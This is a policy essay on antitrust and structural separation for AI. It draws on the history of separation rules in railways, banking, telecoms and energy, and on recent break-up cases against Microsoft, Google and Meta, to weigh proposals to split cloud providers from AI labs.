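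In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, tried an intermediate form of separation. According to *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019), a history of such rules by a legal scholar who later chaired the FTC, larger telephone companies could sell data processing only through a separate company with its own books, officers, staff and equipment. The two could not share a brand name, and the telephone company could not use its spare computing capacity for the new business. The FCC accepted that using the spare capacity might cut costs, but it thought the risk of abuse outweighed the possible savings.

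Some services mixed transmission with processing and did not fit the rule. In 1980 the FCC redrew the line between the two and limited the requirement for separate subsidiaries to the two largest companies, AT&T and GTE. In 1986 it replaced that requirement with equal-access rules, saying that separation had deprived the public of efficiency and innovation. An appeals court twice rejected the FCC's reasons for thinking the weaker rules would be enough.

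### The commodities clause

At the start of the 20th century, six railways owned 90% of America's anthracite, or hard coal. Independent mines complained that the railways did not give them enough wagons. Congress responded with the Hepburn Act of 1906, whose commodities clause barred railways, from May 1908, from carrying across state lines any goods that they had mined or made, owned in whole or in part, or had "any interest, direct or indirect" in. Railways could still carry supplies for their own use. Oil and gas interests kept pipelines out of the clause, and several senators won an exemption for timber by arguing that railways built to haul it would go bankrupt.

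The government soon sued railways that had kept their mines. In *United States v. Delaware & Hudson* (1909), it argued that the clause required them to sell all their mines and shares in mining companies. These railways carried about four-fifths of the country's anthracite across state lines, and they or their subsidiaries had mined 70–75% of that coal.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the clause but read it narrowly. A railway broke the law only if it still owned the coal, or had a legal interest in it, while carrying it. The railway could therefore sell the coal at the mine and transport it for the buyer. It could also carry coal for a genuinely separate company in which it held shares, because shareholders do not own a company's goods. The judges wanted to avoid deciding whether Congress could forbid railways to own mines. They also noted that the Senate had rejected two amendments that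 would have covered shareholdings.

Railways made use of the ruling. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's account of a 1915 case, the Delaware, Lackawanna and Western set up a coal company with $6.8 million of capital and planned to sell it the coal at the mouth of the mine. The railway's vice-president was also the coal company's president, and the two firms shared directors and an office building. Their contract effectively barred the coal company from doing business with anyone else. The Court held that the two were not trading at arm's length. By 1920, after a case about a holding company that owned both a railway and a coal company, the test had become whether one business controlled the other.

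The courts took 14 years to close most of a gap that one sentence in the Act could have prevented. Railways still dominated coal afterwards, and Khan notes that some critics blamed J.P. Morgan and other large banks, which had interests in several of the companies. Cloud firms hold shares in AI labs, so a law that barred them from running a lab but did not cover shareholdings would have the same gap.

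### Two separations in banking

Glass-Steagall, the usual name for four sections of the Banking Act of 1933, separated deposit-taking from the securities business. Banks could not underwrite or deal in most securities, and securities firms could not take deposits. Banks also could not have an affiliate "engaged principally" in securities, or share officers and directors with such a firm. J.P. Morgan chose to remain a deposit bank, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley.

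The word "principally" weakened the separation. In 1987 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, let some banks' affiliates earn up to 5% of their revenue from securities that the banks could not handle. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996. In 1998 Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurance group that owned a large investment bank, counting on Congress to change the law before the merged company had to sell anything. In 1999 Congress repealed the sections on affiliates and shared officers, so one parent company could again own both a bank and a securities firm, but it kept the limits on what a bank could do itself.

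The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 separated banks from ordinary commerce. In Khan's example, a bank that owned a copper business could refuse loans to rival copper companies or press borrowers to buy its copper. The Act required bank holding companies to give up their non-banking subsidiaries within two years, except those closely related to banking. But it covered only companies that controlled two or more banks. By 1970 the country's six largest banks had each set up a holding company with a single bank to enter other businesses. That year Congress extended the Act to one-bank holding companies.

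### Europe's electricity and gas networks

The European Union tightened its separation rules in stages. Its laws of the 1990s required electricity and gas companies to keep separate accounts for their networks, and laws passed in 2003 required separate legal entities. An inquiry by the European Commission then found that companies owning both a network and a supply business still had reason to favour their own suppliers and lacked incentives to invest in lines that would help competitors.

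In 2009 the EU made ownership separation the standard model for high-voltage lines and major gas pipelines, which means nobody may control both a network and a company that produces or sells the energy. France and Germany led the opposition, and the final laws gave countries two alternatives where an integrated company already owned the network. The company could keep the network but hand its operation to an independent firm, or it could own and run the network through a subsidiary with its own staff, brand and supervisory body.

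Other countries also found weaker forms of separation unsatisfactory. The OECD (2006) reported that complaints about the access that integrated companies gave to their networks had led several governments to strengthen separation. A few had tried to give network managers the incentives of an independent company without changing the owner.

### What the studies found

The evidence on costs and benefits is mixed. The OECD recommends that governments consider separation but warns that its benefits may not always justify it. Dounoukos and Henderson (2013), two telecoms lawyers, cite a draft from an OECD working party that found insufficient evidence in favour of separation. By 2004, the United States had moved away from separation in telecoms. The FTC (2004) noted that local telephone companies were no longer legal monopolies.

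Some of the better measurements of separation's effects come from electricity. Kwoka, Pollitt and Sergici (2010) studied American utilities that sold their power stations in the 1990s and early 2000s. Utilities became less efficient at distributing electricity when their state ordered the sale, but not when they chose to sell. Gugler, Rammerstorfer and Schmitt (2013) found that ownership separation was associated with lower total investment in European electricity. Because AI depends heavily on investment, this finding is a reason for caution about copying the energy rules.

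The case for Glass-Steagall also looks weaker in hindsight. Its supporters feared that banks would sell bad securities to the public to get their own loans repaid. Kroszner and Rajan (1994) found that securities underwritten by bank affiliates before the Act defaulted less often than similar ones underwritten by independent investment banks. Investors seem to have known about the conflict of interest and avoided the riskiest securities when a bank was selling them.

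Television provides a more favourable case. From 1970 the FCC barred the three national networks from syndicating their own programmes and from taking a financial interest in the programmes they aired from independent producers. The number of independent stations rose from 65 in 1970 to 340 in 1990, and Khan counts this as a success for the rules. But the FCC observed in 1978 that satellites were opening the market to new networks, so the rules probably deserve only part of the credit.

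### Proposals to separate cloud from models

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes separating the cloud layer from the models and applications above it. Cloud providers would then sell computing power much as utilities sell electricity. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several forms of separation, including one that would force large technology companies to sell their cloud businesses and one that would stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for chartering AI companies also contains a separation rule.

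*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a blueprint from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, is the most detailed proposal and includes a draft bill. Starting twelve months after the bill became law, no company that rents out basic computing power or development platforms could own, control or have a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or online software. The draft treats 25% of a company's shares, profits or board appointments as control. A beneficial interest means access to sensitive information or the ability to affect strategy, so a small shareholding could count. Nobody could work for a cloud provider and one of these businesses at the same time. Cloud providers could still use AI to improve their own operations, and companies that use their data centres only for themselves would be exempt.

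The case for these proposals rests on four premises: that cloud providers have the motive and means to hurt labs that depend on them, that conduct rules cannot stop them, that the benefits of separation would outweigh its harms, and that separation would spread control.

### Would a cloud provider squeeze its rivals?

Suppose a lab pays a cloud provider $10 billion a year, of which $3 billion is profit. The lab's customers pay it $20 billion a year, and the provider earns a 50% profit margin on its own competing model. If the provider cuts the lab off and a share *d* of the lab's customers move to the provider's model, the provider gains $10 billion × *d* in profit. It loses the $3 billion, so cutting off the lab is profitable only if *d* is more than 30%. If the lab's customers spread evenly over the four remaining developers, including the provider, *d* is 25% and the provider loses money.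 The lab might also move to another cloud, and then the provider would gain almost nothing.

This argument against the premise is good in normal times but weaker when chips are scarce. The provider can then rent the lab's capacity to someone else at the same price, so it loses nothing by cutting off the lab and may win customers. It can also favour its own lab in less drastic ways, such as by delivering new chips to it first. Ramzanali cites an FTC report which found that one of the largest cloud providers had prioritised a big AI developer it had partnered with over a start-up when supplying scarce chips. In August 2025, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were built only into the platforms of cloud providers with a financial stake in their developer.

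Google depends on revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unlikely to refuse them openly. Favouritism during a shortage is more plausible, and outsiders would find it hard to detect.

### Could conduct rules do the job?

Congress could require cloud providers to treat all customers alike. Narechania and Sitaraman see such neutrality rules as an alternative to separation, but they think separation is easier to administer. A regulator can see whether a cloud provider owns a lab, but would struggle to tell whether a lab waited three weeks for chips because of favouritism or a late delivery. Narechania and Sitaraman have less hope for antitrust suits, because American courts rarely force a company to deal with rivals on fair terms and a case can take years.

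Separation also needs policing, and regulators would first have to define which products it covers. Ramzanali's draft defines an AI model so broadly that it would include a spam filter, and the databases and security tools that cloud providers sell often contain models. Amazon's cloud division alone advertised 356 products in 2025. The FCC had far fewer services to classify in 1971, and it had to revise its definitions within nine years. Ramzanali wants the federal standards institute, NIST, to publish a list of cloud product categories, but the ban would take effect even if it didn't. Companies with products that are hard to classify would lobby over the list or go to court.

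Separate owners can also favour each other by contract. A cloud provider that owns no AI lab might promise its newest chips to its largest customer, as railways used exclusive contracts when they could no longer own the coal. This is partly why most American separation rules came with a duty to serve everyone on equal terms, as Khan points out, and why Ramzanali recommends both. Separation would make conduct rules easier to enforce, because the provider would have less reason to break them, but those rules would still be needed.

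### What separation would cost

Designing chips, data centres and models together can make all three more efficient. Narechania and Sitaraman accept this for chips and cloud and would not separate those layers for now. They also acknowledge that combining chips built for particular AI tasks with models and applications may have advantages, which weakens the case for where they draw the line.

The best reply is that OpenAI and Anthropic both reached the frontier on rented hardware. Anthropic also trains on chips designed by Google and Amazon. Contracts can therefore achieve at least some of what common ownership does. Meta, which owns its data centres, used less compute than either company at the end of 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic had unusually close ties to their cloud providers. For example, OpenAI helped design one of Microsoft's chips, and a strict separation law might end such partnerships.

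Ramzanali suggests that shareholders might even gain from a separation. Investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts, and some customers avoid a cloud provider that competes with them. If this is true, it is unclear why no large cloud company has split itself up. At Alphabet, part of the reason is that the founders want to keep the company whole, but investors in Amazon and Microsoft have not forced a split either.

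The gain from separation would be the products that independent firms never build because they expect a cloud provider to copy them. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that investors avoid markets where they expect such copying. Nobody has measured the gains or the costs of separation for AI, and the electricity studies suggest that forced separation can be expensive. The premise that the gains exceed the costs is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is weak.

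### Would control spread?

Separation would leave the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration unchanged, because each lab would use the same share of compute and each cloud provider would earn the same share of revenue. But a lab and its supplier would no longer answer to the same board. Google's present owners, for example, could no longer decide by themselves both how its models develop and which of its rivals get computing power.

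In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman shares Corrigan's worry about the political influence of large firms. Two companies with different interests would be less able to influence politics than one, unless they lobbied together. They often would lobby together, because a cloud provider earns more when its biggest customers grow.

The more serious objection is that separation might leave fewer companies developing frontier models. Google is one of the few companies with enough money and hardware to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and separation would take away part of that advantage. Amazon and Microsoft would have to give up their smaller in-house labs, which might not survive alone.

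Supporters can answer that a cloud provider with no lab of its own would want as many labs as possible to rent from it. This would help new labs that can raise the money to rent, but there are few of those at the frontier. Separation would probably divide control between layers but do little to increase the number of people who decide what frontier models do.

### Dividing Google

Google has businesses in every layer of the AI supply chain, including its Gemini models, and also runs a search engine. Under Ramzanali's draft, the division would look roughly like this:

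| Business | Where it would go | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power and development platforms | Cloud company | Many products include AI models |
| Chip design | Either company | Google DeepMind needs the chips, and so do cloud customers |
| Gemini and the sale of access to it | Search company | Cloud customers now buy it with their computing power |
| Gmail, Docs and other online software | Search company | It runs on shared data centres |
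| Search, YouTube and advertising | Search company | They use AI models throughout |
| Data centres | Divided between the two | Someone must decide who gets which |

The data centres would be the hardest part to separate. Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of about a third of Google's AI chips at the end of 2025. The search company could keep whatever it needed for its own use, because the draft exempts private data centres. Both companies would want the newest chips, and for years they would probably share buildings, software and engineers' know-how. The draft allows twelve months for the separation, whereas railways had nearly two years to prepare for the much simpler commodities clause.

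Alphabet could not find a buyer for its cloud company. The firms rich enough are mostly other cloud providers, which would make the market more concentrated by buying it, or companies that the same law would bar from owning it. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, was worth only about $48 billion in May 2025, roughly one-fortieth as much as one of its largest rivals. Alphabet would instead have to give its shareholders shares in the new company, which requires no buyer or cash.

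That would leave both companies with the same owners on the first day. If the new shares carried the same votes as the old ones, Larry Page and Sergey Brin would still control both the cloud and the lab. Ramzanali's draft appears to cover this, because it extends the ban to anyone who controls a cloud provider. The founders would have to give up control of one of the companies. The ban would not affect ordinary investors who own a little of both, unless they could influence strategy.

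The same division would have odd results at other companies. Microsoft would have to separate its cloud from Office, Outlook and the rest of its online software, a much larger change than losing its AI models. Amazon would have to part with the cloud division that earns about 60% of its operating income, because its online shop uses AI. A narrower law could bar cloud providers only from training or selling frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon would then probably keep their clouds and drop their models, and only Google would face a difficult choice.

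### Could an independent lab pay for frontier training?

If the law put Google DeepMind in the search company, advertising would continue to pay for its models. A stricter law might make DeepMind a separate company, as in AI Now's proposal to keep model developers out of other AI markets. It would then have to rent its computing power. At an assumed $2 an hour per H100 equivalent, the roughly 1.6 million that DeepMind was using at the end of 2025 would cost about $28 billion a year.

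An independent lab can pay bills of this size, since Anthropic already spends on compute and infrastructure at a higher rate. DeepMind has a strong model and an obvious first customer, since the search company would need Gemini from the start. DeepMind could probably raise the money, although it would have to sell more and might do less research that has no commercial use.

Separation could make it harder for weaker labs to raise money, because much of the early funding for independent labs came from cloud providers. By 2025 Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google at least $2 billion. Ramzanali's draft would forbid a stake as large as Microsoft's in OpenAI, and smaller ones if they gave the investor influence or sensitive information. A new lab would need to raise that money from investors who don't earn it back by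 selling the lab computing power.

The cloud companies would also have trouble financing new data centres. Profits from advertising, software and online shopping now help to pay for them, and cover the losses if demand for AI falls short. A separate Google cloud company would have to borrow against its customers' contracts, relying heavily on just two customers. Lenders would charge more for that risk, or lend less. Frontier training would probably grow more slowly, which may please people who fear an AI race but will not please those who fear falling behind China.

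The exemption for private data centres creates the largest loophole, because a company could keep its lab by no longer renting out computing power. Google would lose a large business if it did this, but SpaceXAI might do it quickly. If renting data centres to Anthropic counts as a cloud service, SpaceXAI would have to choose between keeping Anthropic as a tenant and developing its own models. Anthropic could then lose the computing power to a rival because of a law meant to protect it. Congress could close the loophole by applying the ban to everyone who owns more than a certain amount of compute. Meta would then have to give up either its data centres or its lab, and no frontier developer could own the hardware it trains on.

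## Antitrust suits and court-ordered break-ups

Congress would have to pass a new law to separate cloud providers from AI labs, but the government can already sue a monopolist under the Sherman Act of 1890, and a court that finds a violation can order a break-up. Since 2020, federal agencies have used the Act to try to break up Google, in two cases, and Meta. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts their record against the big technology companies at 0-3, although none of the three cases is over.

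### What the government must prove

Having a monopoly is legal in the United States, but Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it illegal to "monopolize". Courts have read this as requiring that a firm has monopoly power in a relevant market and that it gained or kept that power wilfully, rather than by growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". For example, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied both elements in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001).

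Monopoly power is a high degree of market power. Direct proof of it is rare, so judges usually infer it from a dominant share of a market that newcomers cannot easily enter. The market includes any product that customers would accept as a reasonable substitute and that could restrain prices fairly soon. Microsoft had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs, and more than 80% even with Apple's system included. Courts had treated shares of 75% to 87% as predominant in earlier cases. Newcomers also faced a strong barrier to entry, because users wanted the system with the most applications and developers wrote applications for the system with the most users.

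The government must then show that the firm's conduct harmed competition, not merely a competitor. The firm can reply that its conduct was competition on the merits, for example because it improved the product. If the government cannot rebut this, it must show that the harm outweighs the benefit. Judges look at the effect of the conduct and consider the firm's intentions only as a clue to that effect.

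One way Microsoft illegally excluded rivals was by forbidding PC makers, in its contracts, to remove the icon for its browser, Internet Explorer. Many PC makers did not want to install a second browser beside it, because two browsers confused beginners, who then made expensive calls to the helpline. The rule therefore kept out the rival browser Netscape Navigator. Microsoft did this to protect Windows, since developers might one day have built applications on Navigator that would run on any operating system. The court rejected most of Microsoft's justifications.

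### A lab that wins by better research

Suppose a lab's models learn to do most of its research, and within two years the lab is far ahead of everyone else. It signs no exclusive contracts and buys no rivals, but customers leave the other labs and it ends up with 90% of frontier model sales.

The government could probably prove monopoly power, because customers who need the strongest model would have no good substitute and nobody could build one soon. The lab would argue that the market also includes cheaper open-weight models, which might greatly reduce its share. But the case would fail however the judge defined the market, because the lab gained its position by having a better product. The lab could even charge as much as customers would pay, since American law treats a high price as evidence of monopoly power, not an offence.

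If the lab used its best model only internally, it would have no sales of that model, so the government could not prove even monopoly power.

The lab would break the law if it protected its lead by shutting others out, for example by paying cloud providers to turn its rivals away or refusing to sell its model to companies that also bought from another lab. A court could forbid that conduct, but the lead that came from research would still be lawful.

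High market shares are also weaker evidence of monopoly power in a young industry. In *United States v. Google LLC*, the remedies decision in the Google search case, Judge Amit Mehta (2025) recorded OpenAI's calculation that it had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024. Courts had called shares in that range predominant, but Mehta found the field "highly competitive" because many well-funded new firms had entered and were constantly competing for the lead in quality.

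### Standard Oil and AT&T

Standard Oil used its control over the transport of oil to exclude rival refiners and drillers. The government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made the parent company distribute its shares in more than thirty subsidiaries to its own shareholders. John D. Rockefeller therefore owned the same fraction of each successor as he had owned of the whole, and control became less concentrated only as shareholders sold their shares.

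The AT&T case was about a similar bottleneck. AT&T's group of companies, the Bell System, employed about a million people and provided more than 85% of America's local telephone service, a similar share of long-distance service and 82% of telephone equipment. A rival long-distance company could reach customers only through Bell's local lines, and a rival manufacturer's telephones were useless unless Bell connected them. In 1974 the Justice Department accused AT&T of refusing both kinds of connection and of steering its local companies' orders to its own manufacturer, Western Electric.

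Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) point out in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* that regulators had already been setting rules for Bell's conduct for more than sixty years. A 1956 court decree had even required Bell to license its existing patents. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division when the trial began in 1981, thought regulation was part of the problem. If a regulator holds down the profit on local calls, the company has a reason to seek higher profits in less regulated markets by excluding competitors there. Baxter resisted pressure from the Defense Department and the Reagan administration to settle the case.

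AT&T agreed to a break-up in a January 1982 settlement. Two years later its local companies became seven independent regional firms, which had to give every long-distance carrier equal access and could not manufacture equipment. Because AT&T settled, the case is weak evidence that judges will impose a break-up on a firm that refuses to. The division was also much easier than most because the local companies were already separate businesses.

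### What break-ups did to innovation

Many people feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Laboratories, which had invented the transistor and the solar cell. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested this fear with patent data. They compared narrow fields of technology in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with similar fields in which it had not. Patenting by American inventors followed nearly the same path in both sets of fields from 1970 to 1982, and then the Bell fields pulled ahead. From then through 1990, they had 19% more patents than the comparison predicts (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year.

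Other companies produced the increase. Firms that had already patented in the same area accounted for about half of it, and firms with no earlier patents for 37%. The share of equipment that Bell's successors bought from Western Electric fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

Because no single company was an obvious match for Bell, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared it with a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had matched Bell's patent counts up to 1981. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this synthetic company, a drop of 24%. But they filed about 16 more patents a year that ranked in the top tenth of their field by later citations, a gain of 37% over Bell's earlier average. Bell seems to have dropped its minor projects first.

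The estimate may exaggerate Bell's decline. IBM makes up almost half of the synthetic company, and it may have patented more once it was free of its own break-up case, which the government dropped on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. Bell may also have chosen fields that were about to boom in the 1980s anyway, although the parallel paths before 1982 count against this. Patents are a rough measure of invention, but spending on research in the industry also rose.

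Watzinger and Schnitzer used the same approach on Standard Oil and found 14.9% more patents in oil-related fields after the company's 1911 break-up. Two cases with similar results make it hard to argue that breaking up a dominant firm must harm innovation.

Both companies owned a bottleneck that capable rivals needed, and the break-ups let those rivals do work they were ready to do. In AI, a cloud provider or a chip designer might hold such a bottleneck, but a lab that rents its hardware does not. Splitting OpenAI into two smaller labs would therefore give no excluded rival access to anything it needs, and it would leave each half with less compute. The Bell break-up is weak evidence on whether such a split would help innovation.

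### The order to split Microsoft

The government sued Microsoft in May 1998, and in June 2000 the trial judge ordered it to split into an operating-system company and an applications company. A year later the appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly but threw out the break-up order.

The D.C. Circuit overturned the Microsoft break-up order partly because of the judge's haste. He had refused to hold a hearing on disputed facts about the remedy, and had explained the largest corporate punishment in decades in four paragraphs. The court had also reversed or sent back his other findings against Microsoft, so the order no longer matched the offence. He had given secret interviews to reporters during the case as well, and the court assigned a new judge.

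The advice to the new judge, which has mattered more since, was that a court should have "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before ordering a break-up. Liability requires much less, since the government only has to show that the conduct seemed capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly's survival, according to an analysis on PYMNTS, a business news site.

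Suppose, for illustration, that a monopolist would have had a 30% chance of losing its position by now if it had behaved lawfully. A court could find it liable because its conduct made a real difference. But the monopoly would more likely than not exist anyway, so a court following the 2001 advice would probably not break up the company. Excluding a rival also tends to destroy the evidence of how the market would otherwise have developed. Nobody can say, for example, how large Netscape would have become.

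The appeals court added that most of the firms courts had dissolved were formed by mergers and could still be divided along internal lines. A company that grew from within may have only one research department and one sales force, and Microsoft said it was such a company. Later in 2001, the Justice Department stopped seeking a break-up and settled for rules on Microsoft's conduct.

### Google search: data for rivals, but no sale of Chrome

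Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make it their default search engine, under contracts that shut out competitors. About half of all American searches went through those defaults, which also deprived rivals of the data on users' behaviour that a search engine needs to improve.

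The government asked the court to make Google sell its browser, Chrome, and later the Android operating system if other measures failed. Mehta refused both requests in September 2025. He wrote that Google had not used either product to carry out its illegal restraints. He credited much of Google's success to good engineering and shrewd decisions, and some to Microsoft's failure to take mobile phones seriously.

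He ordered these measures instead, for six years:

- Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, its voice assistant or its Gemini AI app.
- It must share some of its search index and its data on users' behaviour with "qualified competitors", which can include AI firms.
- It must sell those competitors search results and search advertisements, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they build their own technology.

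Google can still pay Apple and others to feature its products, as long as the deals are not exclusive. Mehta thought a ban on payments would badly hurt the companies that receive them.

AI changed the case while it was under way. No witness at the liability trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness on remedies did. Mehta thought chatbots might loosen Google's hold on search without a break-up, and he extended the rules to Gemini so that Google could not carry its dominance into the new market. The evidence he cited was mixed. Searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, but Google's searches in the United States had risen by 1.5–2% since it began putting AI-written answers above its results.

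In late October 2026, almost a year after his final order, Mehta said he was worried that preparations for the data sharing were still dragging on (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). Both sides have appealed. Google maintains that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*). The government wants to end Google's payments for default status. The states that sued with it say in a filing that Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The two sides had asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, but the appeals court chose January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

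### Google's advertising exchange

The second Google case seemed better suited to a break-up. It concerned DFP, the software with which websites manage their advertising space, and AdX, the exchange that auctions it. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had monopolised the markets for both products and had illegally tied them together. Google had entered these markets through acquisitions, chiefly that of DoubleClick in 2008. Brinkema found that Google had both gained and kept its advertising monopolies illegally, whereas Mehta had found only that it kept its search monopoly illegally.

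The government asked her to order the sale of AdX, the release of the code that decides DFP's auctions and, if these were not enough, the sale of the rest of DFP. In an opinion unsealed on 16 September 2026 she called such remedies "neither realistic nor needed". National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* gives the fullest account of her reasons:

- Lawful causes had contributed substantially to Google's position, including demand from advertisers who came through its search engine, so the government had not met the causal test from the Microsoft case.
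- No court had ever ordered a divestiture because of a tie between integrated technology products.
- The government had not identified a viable buyer for AdX.
- AdX depends on Google systems that run to more than 100 million lines of code, and comparable migrations have taken five to eight years. Google could put conduct rules into effect within 15 months.
- The government's case came down to distrust, and courts must presume that companies will obey their orders.

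She conceded that the illegal acquisition of the monopolies made the question "arguably closer" than in the search case.

Her conduct remedies require Google to let rival ad servers receive live bids from AdX on the same terms as DFP, connect both products to the open-source bidding system Prebid, and let publishers take their data elsewhere. Google may no longer stop publishers from setting different minimum prices on different exchanges. The government's expert estimated that this change alone would cut AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6%. A monitor with access to Google's staff and source code will check compliance for six years; the government had asked for 15.

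The Department of Justice (2026) called the outcome substantial relief and stressed that Brinkema had accepted ending a monopoly as a proper aim of a remedy, which Google had disputed. That principle may help in later cases, but in this one she did not order Google to sell any assets.

In September 2025, the European Commission took a different view of the same business, deciding that DFP had given AdX an unfair advantage in bidding and that Google's tools for advertisers steered demand to AdX. According to Digiday's *Google, the ‘Teflon monopolist,’ braces for even more challenges*, it gave Google 60 days to propose how it would address the conflicts of interest across its advertising business, and warned that it might impose its own remedy, possibly including a sale. Google acts for both the seller and the buyer and also runs the auction, so a regulator who starts from that conflict will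 naturally consider a sale of one of the parts. Brinkema asked how far illegal conduct had caused the monopoly, which made a sale much harder to justify. But the Commission had not ordered a sale either, and Alphabet's share price jumped after the Commission's decision.

### The case against Meta

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, so he did not have to decide on a remedy.

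The FTC's suit against Meta failed because the judge held that Meta has no monopoly at present, whether or not it had one when it bought the two companies, according to Koenig's *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal* (2026). The FTC had defined the market as "personal social networking services", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. Meta showed that its apps had changed. Friends' posts now make up less than 15% of posts in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to the brief quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Most of the rest competes with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC has appealed, with the support of more than two dozen states, and the appeals court will also hear that case in January.

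An antitrust suit over AI would face a similar problem, because the market could change before trial. A suit filed against a chatbot company two years ago might have focused on the market for chatbots, but by trial the important market would have been for agents that do whole jobs. If the judge decided that the chatbot market no longer existed, the company could win the case even if it had competed unfairly in that market.

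### Entanglement, buyers and the speed of change

Entanglement is an obstacle to a break-up, but a defendant can create it. Brinkema found that Google made DFP and AdX harder to separate by combining them into a single product in 2018. If courts refuse to break up a company because its parts are entangled, every large company has a reason to entangle its parts. A judge would probably find Google's AI lab at least as hard to extract as AdX.

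The lack of a buyer is a weaker reason. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) reports that several interested companies testified in the ad tech case but could not commit to a purchase before examining the business, and no sensible buyer could have done more at that stage. Brinkema had reason to worry about who could afford AdX, since a purchase by Microsoft, for example, would raise its own antitrust problems. But Standard Oil and AT&T needed no buyer, because they gave the shares in the new companies to their existing shareholders. That method would work less well for AdX, which depends on Google's systems for nearly everything.

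Judges also said that these markets change too fast for a break-up. The Microsoft appeals court wrote that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry", and the Meta case supports this. Yet the same court warned that rapid change can make conduct rules obsolete too. Montoya criticizes both Google judges for treating AI as a reason for restraint, and says that AI has so far helped Google in search. The near-monthly gains of Google's Gemini models make that plausible. Judges who expect a technology to erode a monopoly should at least consider whether the monopolist owns it.

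Montoya's best argument is that Google had introduced a new tactic each time it dropped an old one that customers resented, and had violated remedies imposed in other countries. Brinkema did not think this justified a divestiture, and relied on the threat of contempt proceedings and private lawsuits. The Department of Justice had argued in a brief that without a structural remedy the court would become a "central planner" of the advertising market. Mehta's trouble with delays in the search case supports that argument. But Google told Brinkema that the government's lead economist had admitted under her questioning that well-designed and well-enforced conduct rules would make a divestiture unnecessary.

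The refusals seem to apply the 2001 causal test fairly, but they seem less convincing as predictions that conduct rules will work. Under that test, a court must be more certain before breaking up a company than before leaving a proven monopolist intact. Congress or the Supreme Court could reverse that preference.

### Years from complaint to remedy

| Case | Complaint | Decision on remedy, or end of case | Years | Result |
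|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | May 1911 | 4.5 | Break-up |
| AT&T | November 1974 | January 1982 | 7.1 | Break-up by settlement, complete in 1984 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | November 2002 | 4.5 | Conduct rules, after the reversal of a break-up |
| Google search | October 2020 | September 2025 | 4.9 | Conduct rules; both sides have appealed |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025 | 4.9 | Judgment for Meta; the FTC has appealed |
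| Google ad tech | January 2023 | September 2026 | 3.6 | Conduct rules; Google plans to appeal |

These figures don't include the time it takes to carry out a remedy. In mid-November the parties in the ad tech case were still working on the final judgment, according to Digiday's *Google's antitrust troubles aren't over*. A divestiture would take longer, because a court would probably suspend it during the appeal. Brinkema said conduct rules had the advantage that Google could start following them at once.

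A suit filed against an AI company today would reach a decision on remedy in mid-2030 at the pace of the ad tech case, and in late 2031 at the pace of the search case, which the government filed two years before ChatGPT came out. If Dylan Patel is right that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the available compute by 2028, they would have held that control for years before a court decided on a remedy.

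Courts can go faster. The Microsoft trial began five months after the complaint was filed, and the judge ordered a break-up about two years after the filing. But he saved time partly by skipping the hearing on remedies, which was one of the reasons the appeals court threw out his order.

### What antitrust can do about lawfully gained control

Antitrust law can stop a company from using an old monopoly to take over a new market. Judge Mehta's rules already limit how Google distributes Gemini, although Google's offence was in search. A court could impose similar limits on a chip designer that sold scarce processors only to buyers who accepted exclusive deals, or on a cloud provider that tied its computing power to its own models. Such limits would address Andrew Ferguson's concern about upstream chokepoints and help new labs reach customers and hardware.

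An antitrust suit can do little about a firm whose power comes mostly from merit. Courts still quote a 1945 judgment that the successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". Some firms, like Google, owe their power to both lawful and unlawful conduct. Under the causal test, the more of that power a firm earned lawfully, the harder it is to break the firm up. A leading AI lab would have a strong claim to this protection, since it could point to its research, talent and early bets on scale.

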